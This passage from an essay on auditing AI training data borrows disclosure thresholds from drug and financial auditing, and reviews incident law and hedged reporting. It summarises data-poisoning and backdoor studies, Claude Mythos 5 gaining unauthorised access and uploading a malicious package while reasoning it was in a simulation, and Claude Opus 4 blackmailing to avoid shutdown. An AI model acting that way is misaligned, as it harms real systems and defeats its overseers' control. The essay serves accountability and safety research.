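Drug regulators have used limits of this kind for decades. A newly synthesised drug nearly always contains traces of other substances, and chemists can't identify all of them. The guideline ICH Q3A, which regulators and drug companies in Europe, Japan and the United States developed together, sets three levels for each impurity. The levels in the table are from the FDA's *Q3A Impurities in New Drug Substances* (2008).

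| Level | Daily dose up to 2 g | Daily dose above 2 g | What the company should do above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 0.05% | 0.03% | State the amount |
| Identification | 0.10% or 1.0 mg a day, whichever is lower | 0.05% | Determine the chemical structure |
| Qualification | 0.15% or 1.0 mg a day, whichever is lower | 0.05% | Provide evidence that this amount is safe |

The limit in milligrams matters because a percentage doesn't show how much of the impurity a patient swallows. In one of the guideline's examples, an impurity makes up 0.14% of a drug with a daily dose of 0.8 g. That is below the 0.15% limit, but it comes to 1.1 mg a day, which is above the limit in milligrams, so the company needs evidence of safety. Lower limits can apply to unusually toxic impurities.

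Auditors of AI models could test whether an influence is harmful without identifying its source, as drug companies can with impurities. A company can list an unidentified impurity in a drug's specification by giving it a label, such as the time it takes to pass through the testing equipment, and a limit on its amount. Without knowing which data caused the remaining 6% of recommendations, an auditor could still check whether they lead buyers to worse products.

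The drug limits apply to rounded measurements, so an impurity of 0.0963% counts as 0.10% and doesn't exceed a limit of 0.10%. The guideline can allow rounding because it also expects the laboratory's method to be sensitive enough to measure impurities at the reporting threshold. An auditor who retrains only a handful of models can't measure training influence with comparable precision.

A more serious difference is that a chemist can isolate each impurity and test it, while the auditor has only a remainder that may combine ordinary recommendations with the effects of several sources. The guideline also excludes contaminants from outside the manufacturing process, which it leaves to the rules on good manufacturing practice. The closest equivalent to such a contaminant is a dataset that someone slipped into training, so the drug limits offer no precedent for tolerating such a dataset, even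 a small one.

Limits based on harm also depend on figures that the client often supplies. If an extra recommendation cost buyers $400 instead of $200, the limit would fall to 3.5 points. An average can hide a rare disaster, such as a recommended part that injures someone. The harm may also depend on the unknown source, because a six-point shift could cost buyers little if it reflects an ordinary preference but a great deal if the source steers the largest orders to one supplier.

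### A trigger for investigation

Some auditors may prefer a threshold that starts an investigation without requiring immediate publication. Publishing an unattributed share before anyone has investigated it could start a rumour about hidden data that a few more training runs would have dispelled. A fixed threshold also stops people from dismissing an early sign. It might have led OpenAI to look for the cause of its models' goblin habit after the first increase instead of waiting for a larger one.

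The approach fails when the investigation can't succeed. If the six points come from the starting checkpoint, the auditor could search the listed data for months and find nothing. Meanwhile the client could refuse to publish anything because the investigation was still open.

A deadline would prevent this, as long as the auditor has to publish something when it expires. Under the drug guideline, a company that can't identify an impurity above the identification threshold should summarize the failed laboratory work in its application. Similarly, an auditor who has found no cause by the deadline should publish the size of the remainder and describe the tests.

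### Why the amount of data is a poor guide

An experiment by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities shows that a minimum share of the training data can't serve as a threshold for influence. A developer might propose such a cut-off as a simpler rule, exempting any source below it. The cut-offs in the EU's training data summaries work roughly like this, and they make lists shorter.

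In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make a model produce gibberish after a particular phrase. They trained each of the 24 combinations with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

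The behaviour didn't take hold with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. The researchers measured it using perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 after the phrase meant noticeably degraded text, and the increases at the end of training exceeded 200. The largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't dilute the effect.

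For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. A rule exempting sources below 0.01% would have exempted even a source about 60 times as large. The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data, so no single percentage corresponds to the document count, which is what mattered.

Souly and colleagues got similar results when they continued training an existing model to make it switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned two others to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present. In both cases, success depended mainly on the number of planted examples. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language switching, at a rate that varied with how the researchers had mixed the data.

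Replacing the percentage with a fixed number of documents wouldn't work either. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a small model that acts as an agent. The number of planted examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but producing the behaviour required at least three times as many examples as in the pre-training study. Near the minimum, whether the behaviour took hold depended on the random seed. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that planted behaviour could survive later stages of training, more strongly in larger models, while capability scores barely changed.

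These experiments show that a tiny source can control what a model does in particular circumstances. They all used narrow behaviours that appeared only in response to a cue, so they don't show that 250 documents could raise a general recommendation rate by six points. A limit on the unattributed share would also miss such a tiny source if the test questions didn't contain the cue. The auditor should therefore report any sign of a planted trigger, whatever the size of the source or of the unattributed share.

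### What the law requires on causes

Current rules on AI incidents don't set a limit for unattributed influence, and most require little explanation of causes. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter commit to reporting serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, with a root cause analysis. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act.

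The chapter, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the analysis to describe the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs to the model and any failure or circumvention of safeguards. It doesn't list training data, but it defines "including" as introducing a minimum, so a developer may have to report a training source that it knows contributed. Nothing explicitly requires the developer to look for one. A developer could describe the prompt and the failed filter without explaining why the model tended to give the harmful answer.

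The developer's first incident report is due 2 to 15 days after it learns of its model's involvement, depending on the harm, and can omit the root cause. Updates are due at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and the final report, which must include the root cause, is due within 60 days of resolution. An incident counts as resolved once the developer has taken corrective measures, which can happen before anyone knows the cause. Developers report to the best of their knowledge and must record any required information they don't yet have. This recording duty is the code's closest equivalent to a requirement to disclose an unattributed part, but it doesn't require developers to quantify that part.

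Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025) notes that the Commission's form for these reports follows the same list. A separate draft form covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. *Reporting Template* (2025) asks providers to give their view of possible root causes in the final report. According to DLA Piper (2025), the draft guidance on high-risk systems treats an AI system as a direct cause if the harm wouldn't have occurred without it. An auditor of training data applies the same test one step earlier, asking whether the system would have behaved that way without the data.

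California's SB 53 requires less. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, an incident report contains the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer can complete the report without giving a cause. The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and may not be accessible to the public, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. From January 2027, that office must report to the legislature each year on the incidents it has reviewed. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

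New York and Illinois require developers to report incidents faster than California, which allows 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Illinois also allows 72 hours, or 24 if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sources disagree on when the Illinois requirement begins. National Law Review gives January 2028, but EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* says the law takes effect in January 2027 and only the audits begin in January 2028. Neither state appears to require developers to trace an incident to its training data, and a 72-hour deadline would leave no time to do so.

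A preference for one supplier probably wouldn't count as a serious incident under any of these rules, so the auditor's contract with the client has to establish the duty to disclose the unattributed share.

### A policy for the invented audit

The auditor and the client could have agreed on the following policy before the first retraining run. Its limits are in percentage points. The auditor compares them with the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the remaining rate, and with the one-sided 95% upper bound for missing fine-tuning data.

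| Action | Condition | Result in this audit | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record in the full report | Always | 6 points (4 to 8), or 21% (14% to 29%) of the 28% rate | Includes all these figures |
| Mention in the public summary | Above 3 points | Upper end of 8 points | Mentions the remaining six points |
| Investigate the rate without A and B | Above 7 points | Upper end of 8 points | Starts an investigation |
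| Investigate missing fine-tuning data | Above 7 points | Upper bound of 8 points | Asks the client to rerun its training pipeline |
| Mention regardless of size | A known gap in the list, a refused request, or a sign of concealment or a planted trigger | No list of the data behind the starting checkpoint | Mentions the gap |

The 7-point limit comes from the estimate of harm to buyers. The 3-point limit is about as low as the experiment allows. With five models for each version of the data, the interval extends about 2 points above the estimate, so a limit of 1 point would require a mention even if the estimate were zero.

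The auditor may lower a limit during the audit if the behaviour turns out to be more harmful than expected, but must explain any increase in the public summary. Each investigation lasts up to 60 days, after which the auditor publishes either the cause or an account of what the tests failed to find. The results expire when the client changes the model or its training data, in line with Brundage and colleagues' proposal that audit findings should lapse once their assumptions no longer hold.

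The first step for the rate without A and B is to train 15 more models on each version of the data. If the averages stayed the same, the upper end would fall to 6.9 points, and the auditor could close that investigation. Eight supervised reruns of the client's pipeline could lower the bound on missing fine-tuning data to 4.6 points. More training runs can't fill the gap in the checkpoint's data list, so the auditor has to mention the gap in the public summary until the client obtains that list.

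## Wording the finding

Under the disclosure policy, the public summary of the invented audit must mention the six unexplained percentage points and the missing list of training data for the starting checkpoint. Most people will read only a sentence or two about them, often quoted by someone else, so the auditor should make each sentence accurate on its own.

### What the statement has to contain

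Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit report state its scope, any exclusions and the reasons for them, the level of assurance, and the auditor's conclusions and reservations. The reasoning should be detailed enough for another auditor with the same access to reproduce the key steps. Their proposal concerns audits of a company's safety and security, so a finding about training data needs to include more.

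| Item | In the invented audit | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour measure | The model recommends the supplier on 30% of 1,000 neutrally worded purchasing questions | That the finding covers all purchasing advice |
| Denominator | The 28% average for models retrained on all the listed data, with no base rate subtracted | That 21% is a share of the training data |
| Estimate and interval | 6 points (4 to 8), or 21% (14% to 29%), from five models on each version of the data | That the figure is exact |
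| Listed data | The fine-tuning files, with their hashes | That the auditor saw everything |
| Evidence of completeness | The client's signed statement, and a comparison of levels that limits the net effect of missing fine-tuning data to 8 points | That the auditor confirmed the list |
| Miss rate | 2 of 20 planted six-point sources and 12 of 20 two-point sources | That a source would have turned up if it existed |
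| Not tested | The checkpoint's own training data, rare triggers, and whether unlisted data could sustain the habit without sets A and B | That silence means the auditor found nothing wrong |

The public summary should not use the word "unattributed". A reader who sees "21% unattributed" may conclude that hidden data caused 21% of the behaviour, or at most 21%, and the audit supports neither conclusion. "We don't know what caused the remaining six points" is harder to misread.

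The verb also needs to match the evidence. An auditor who retrained several models without the reviews and forum posts can write that removing those documents lowered the recommendation rate by 22 points. An auditor who has only attribution scores can write only that the method ranked certain documents as the most influential. If the auditor only compared texts, the report can state that the model's answers resemble the reviews, but not that the model learned its preference from them.

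An auditor who finds no other source should describe the search and its miss rate: "We searched the listed data for other sources and found none. In a test, the same search missed 2 of 20 planted sources with effects of about six points." The sentence "We found no evidence of another source" is particularly poor, because an auditor who never looked could truthfully write it.

### Ranges and hedges

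Readers don't interpret words such as "probably" and "unlikely" in an uncertain finding as writers intend. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, asked people in 24 countries what probabilities they thought the panel's phrases meant. The answers were closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside each phrase brought the answers closer to the panel's definitions.

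Readers could therefore take "Missing fine-tuning data is unlikely to have added more than 8 points" to mean that the odds are only slightly better than even. The auditor should add that 8 points is a 95% upper bound.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants noticed when numbers were presented as uncertain, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words. The experiments covered topics such as immigration and global warming, so applying the result to AI audits is an extrapolation. Still, if a client objects that a range will make readers distrust the whole report, the result gives the auditor little reason to replace "4 to 8 points" with "some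 uncertainty remains".

A range can also make readers too confident, because many will assume it accounts for every possible error in the estimate. The auditor should correct this in the sentence after the range: "This range does not account for training data we haven't seen."

### Grades of assurance

Auditors in other industries tell readers how far to rely on a conclusion by offering either limited or reasonable assurance. In accounting, an accountant giving limited assurance usually makes a negative statement, that nothing came to their attention to suggest the accounts were wrong. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence, though not a guarantee. It takes more evidence and supports a positive opinion that the accounts are fair.

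Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that extend this scale. The last column of the table applies these levels to hidden training sources.

| Level | Access relevant to training data | What the auditor could still miss | What it could support about a hidden source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | The company's own statements about its training | Undisclosed training runs and any deliberate concealment | Only a report of what the company said |
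| AAL-2, moderate | Samples of training logs and subsets of the data | Undisclosed training runs, and problems outside the samples | Findings about the datasets the auditor examined |
| AAL-3, high | The training data, and detailed logs with cryptographic evidence of their origin | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring | A claim that no unlisted source had an effect above a stated size |
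| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure | Entirely new methods of evasion | The same claim, even if the company tried to deceive the auditor |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the two highest levels infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, with enough investment.

An assurance level describes the evidence for a finding, so an unchecked data list lowers it but a large unattributed share does not. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Similarly, an auditor with complete records and hundreds of retrained models could be highly confident that 60% of a behaviour has no known source.

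A single level for the whole hypothetical audit would mislead readers. The auditor held the fine-tuning data and retrained models without A and B, which is good evidence of what those sets contributed. But the auditor relies mainly on the client's word that the list is complete, as at AAL-1. The report should therefore give the two claims separate levels. If the client insists on a single level, it should be the lower one, because the client wants to publish a claim about hidden data.

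### Qualified opinions and disclaimers

Financial auditors also have standard forms for saying that something is wrong or that they couldn't find out. *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)* sets out three. The choice among them depends on whether the auditor has found an error or merely lacks evidence, and on whether the effects are pervasive. Effects on figures in the accounts are pervasive if they extend beyond particular items or could represent a substantial proportion of the whole.

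| Problem | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain an error | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor couldn't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a qualified opinion, the auditor approves the accounts "except for" a stated problem. If the evidence is missing, the wording becomes "except for the possible effects of" the problem. An adverse opinion states that the accounts are not fair. In a disclaimer, the auditor expresses no opinion and explains why. Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, kept these forms in its *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), which applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

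A financial auditor gives an opinion on accounts that the company prepared. In a training audit, the equivalent of those accounts is the client's own explanation of the behaviour, such as "the reviews and forum posts caused our model's preference for this supplier".

A qualified opinion is appropriate when the unattributed share is large, provided the auditor has measured it and the known sources still account for most of the behaviour. In the invented audit, the auditor could accept the client's explanation except for the remaining six points, whose cause is unknown. If 60% of the behaviour were unattributed, the gap would be a substantial proportion of the whole, so the auditor should disclaim an opinion on the explanation but still publish the measured effect of the known sources. An adverse opinion would be right if the client claimed that the two sets caused all of the behaviour and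 retraining showed that they caused only a small part.

When nobody can check the data list, the auditor should issue a disclaimer, expressing no opinion on whether an unlisted source contributed. The influence of A and B may itself depend on such a source, so its possible effects aren't confined to the last six points.

The invented audit therefore needs a qualified opinion on what A and B contributed and a disclaimer on hidden sources. Under the accounting standard, an auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole can't give a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report, because the two would contradict each other. A qualified opinion isn't a clean one, but a client could still quote it without the disclaimer. The auditor can make this harder by putting both in the same paragraph.

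Two other rules in the standard are worth copying. A financial auditor who finds an error in specific amounts must quantify its effect in the report or state that this isn't practicable, and must give the reason when evidence is missing. In the invented audit, the auditor can quantify the unexplained remainder but not the checkpoint's influence, and should explain that the client has no list of the checkpoint's training data.

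The reason matters because having no list is different from refusing to share one. If a company's management restricts the auditor's work, the standard requires the auditor to ask management to lift the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor must normally inform the board and look for other ways to get the evidence. If the auditor still can't get it and the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor withdraws if possible and otherwise disclaims an opinion.

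Brundage and colleagues go further and propose that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. They cite the same standard, but readers learn from a disclaimer only that evidence is missing, not what it would have shown. An auditor of training data should likewise name the refusal without suggesting what the data would have shown, since a client may withhold a dataset for ordinary commercial reasons.

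Accountants know these terms, but many readers of an AI audit won't. Some will think a "qualified opinion" means the opinion of a qualified person. The auditor should use the label only beside a plain sentence that explains it.

### The search for the origin of Claude Mythos 5's biased reasoning

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The incident that most concerned the company involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively to justify one's actions. The company looked for the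 cause in the model's training and reported finding no definitive root cause.

The researchers first measured the behaviour in 12 simulated scenarios they had built, running each one five times for a total of 60 runs per model checkpoint. Another model then graded the reasoning in each run from 1 to 10, where 1 was the most aligned. Mythos 5 averaged about 4. Most older models averaged between 4.5 and 5.9, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6.

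Mythos 5 therefore scored better on this measure than most of its predecessors, even though Anthropic considers its behaviour in the incident unusually severe. A cause that explains the scores might not explain the incident.

The researchers then used a language model to search the reinforcement learning runs for milder forms of the behaviour, in which the model recognised a constraint but argued its way around it. For Mythos 5, the search flagged 3.4% of training episodes early in the run, 1.7% midway and 2.0% late. Because the rate didn't increase over training, Anthropic concluded that its training environments don't appear to reward biased reasoning directly.

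This is reasonable evidence against a strong and consistent reward for the habit, but it doesn't rule out the environments as a cause. Rewards in a few tasks could have kept the habit at 2% when it would otherwise have disappeared. The flagged episodes also had little in common with the incident. The model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check what it was doing in 42.1% of them, and that the situation wasn't real in only 0.5%.

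A separate scan of Mythos 5's training episodes found that in about 0.025% of them, the model justified a reckless or dishonest act by calling its environment simulated. Most were computer-use tasks where a flaw had made the intended solution unavailable. Within a group of such tasks, the rate fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late. Opus 5's late rate was higher, at 0.21%, yet it did much better in the 60 simulated runs. The frequency of these acts in training is therefore a poor guide to later behaviour, and Anthropic acknowledges that the link between the mild and severe forms is unclear.

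The most informative test compared two continuations of the same training run. Both started from a checkpoint midway through reinforcement learning, which had an average score of about 5.2. One became the released Mythos 5 and finished at about 4.1. The other trained with more alignment environments, such as tasks made impossible by a legitimate obstacle, where the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. It finished at about 2.8. Anthropic had removed early versions of a few such environments from Mythos 5's training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It now considers the removal a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misalignment.

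Anthropic words much of this well. It states that it found no root cause, defines what the search counted as biased reasoning, and warns that differences in training data make models hard to compare. It also withdraws a July statement that Claude appeared to attack real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It could have written in July that "the model wrote that it was in a simulation", which would not have needed a retraction.

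Anthropic doesn't quantify how much of the biased reasoning remains unexplained. It writes that the extra environments "may account for some of the improvement" in newer models, which could mean a tenth of it or nearly all of it. It also doesn't give a miss rate for its searches of the training episodes, so readers can't tell how many cases it missed. The comparison had only one trained model on each side, so training noise could explain part of the 1.3-point gap. Anthropic had earlier dismissed a small difference between two versions of Mythos 5 because it was within the usual variation between runs.

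A percentage might not have helped, because a score of 4 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a score of 2. Anthropic could instead have written: "In 60 simulated runs, Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1 out of 10 for biased reasoning. A version trained with more alignment environments averaged about 2.8. We trained one model of each kind and don't know how much the gap would vary between training runs. We have not identified the cause of the biased reasoning that remained."

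### How a hypothesis about blackmail became a fact

Anthropic's explanation of an earlier problem shows how quickly a hedge can disappear. In a simulated company, Claude Opus 4 had threatened to reveal an executive's affair to avoid being shut down. It resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. On 8 May 2026, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, set out three possible causes:

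- Training meant to make the model helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally encouraged the behaviour.
- The behaviour had generalised from other parts of Anthropic's training, such as training for capabilities.
- Safety training had failed to cover such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training.

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the gap in safety training was "largely responsible". Nearly all of that training had consisted of ordinary chats, while the test had the model use tools and act by itself. To explain what the model fell back on, they added that it had "most likely" learned how AIs behave from science fiction.

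The researchers' experiments support the conclusion about safety training better than the one about fiction. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants the model to have) and stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. But the researchers added new text without removing the old stories, and a remedy can work without reversing the original cause, so the 46-point drop doesn't show that science fiction caused 71% of the behaviour. Another dataset, which didn't rely on fiction, had Claude advise users on ethical dilemmas. It matched the improvement from a dataset 28 times larger that closely resembled the test.

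The evidence against the other two explanations is uneven. Further reinforcement learning didn't make the behaviour worse, but the researchers used only environments that targeted harmlessness. Their experiment is therefore a fair test of whether safety training encouraged blackmail, but a weak one for capability training.

Another study makes the role of fiction more plausible. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pre-trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI behaviour. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI noticeably increased misaligned behaviour, while adding documents about aligned AI reduced it from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't eliminate them. This is causal evidence that text about AI can shape a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show how much such text contributed to the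 blackmail by Claude Opus 4, a different model with different training data.

Anthropic's wording grew firmer as its audience widened. *Teaching Claude why*, the company's shorter public post, kept "largely responsible" for the explanation that the behaviour came from the pre-trained model and that later training had failed to discourage it. On X, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company wrote that it believed "the original source of the behaviour was internet text" portraying AI as evil. This version dropped "largely" and "most likely", leaving "we believe" as the only hedge.

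Headline writers then dropped the hedge too. Leistner's *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (2026) reports in its text that Anthropic only thought it had found the reason. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) reports that the company had traced the behaviour to science fiction. Much further down, it calls the explanation plausible and adds that it is harder to say whether it is complete. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) has a similarly firm headline, but its opening paragraphs keep "says it thinks" and "most likely".

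On 3 October, nearly five months after Anthropic's posts, Silicon Canals corrected its article, acknowledging that it had presented science fiction as a proven cause. It had also overgeneralised two figures, the 96% blackmail rate and the later results of zero. The corrected article explains that the 96% applies to one constructed scenario and that a zero in this test doesn't prove a model incapable of blackmail elsewhere. It adds that newer models' pre-training data may have included descriptions of the test.

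Anthropic couldn't control the headlines, but it could have made the hedge harder to remove. Anyone can delete "We believe" from the front of the claim and still have a complete sentence. A statement about what the researchers did has no hedge that can be deleted this way: "Training on stories about well-behaved AIs made blackmail less common in our tests. We suspect that Claude learned the behaviour from fiction about AI, but we haven't tested this by removing such fiction from its training data." A journalist who quoted only the second sentence would still tell readers that the cause was unproven. OpenAI's account of its models' goblin habit would have benefited from a similar sentence about the retraining that the company didn't report.

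### Replacing the client's sentence

The client in the invented audit wants to publish "no hidden data source drove this behaviour". The audit doesn't support that sentence, which could mean any of three exclusion claims and leaves unclear which questions it covers. "Drove" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that a source contributed, that it contributed most, or that the behaviour wouldn't have occurred without it. A literal reader might also think "data source" leaves out reward models and scoring code, though most people wouldn't.

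The client may offer "we found no evidence that a hidden data source drove this behaviour" as a compromise. That wording keeps every ambiguity, and an auditor who never looked for a hidden source could truthfully say the same. "Known sources explain 79% of the behaviour" isn't a safe alternative either, because readers can easily misread it in the same ways as "21% unattributed".

What the auditor can write instead depends on the evidence. Suppose first that it was weak, because the auditor couldn't retrain the model and had only attribution scores and the client's signed list:

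> An attribution method ranked reviews and forum posts among the strongest influences on the model's preference for this supplier. We did not retrain the model without them, so we don't know how much of the preference they caused. The client supplied the list of training data, and we could not check that it was complete. We express no opinion on whether other data contributed.

The invented audit has middling evidence, with retrained models and a measured miss rate but no list of the data behind the starting checkpoint:

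> The model recommended the supplier on 30% of 1,000 neutrally worded purchasing questions. Models we retrained on the listed data did so on 28%, and on 6% (95% confidence interval: 4% to 8%) when we removed both the reviews and the forum posts. We don't know what caused the remaining 6%. We searched the listed data for other sources and found none, but when we tested the same search, we missed 2 of 20 planted sources with effects of about six points. We put a 95% upper bound of 8 points on the net amount that missing fine-tuning data added to the 30%. Nobody gave us a list of the data used to train the starting checkpoint, so we express no opinion on whether an unlisted source there contributed.

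If the client has room for only one sentence, the auditor could suggest this one: "Most of the model's preference for this supplier disappeared when auditors removed certain reviews and forum posts from its training data, but they could not check all the data behind the model." The result and its limit are in the same sentence, so a client that cut the second half would be altering the auditor's wording.

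For strong evidence, suppose the developer had kept the random seeds, code and complete records, and that repeating the whole training run reproduced the model exactly:

> We trained a model from the recorded random starting weights, using only the data, reward models and code on the attached list. Its weights matched the audited model's exactly. No training data outside the list contributed to the audited model. We have not established which listed items caused its preference for this supplier, or what shaped the other AI models that wrote some of the listed text.

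If the hardware couldn't reproduce the weights exactly, the auditor would have to replace "no training data outside the list contributed" with a limit in percentage points and the range of questions it applies to.
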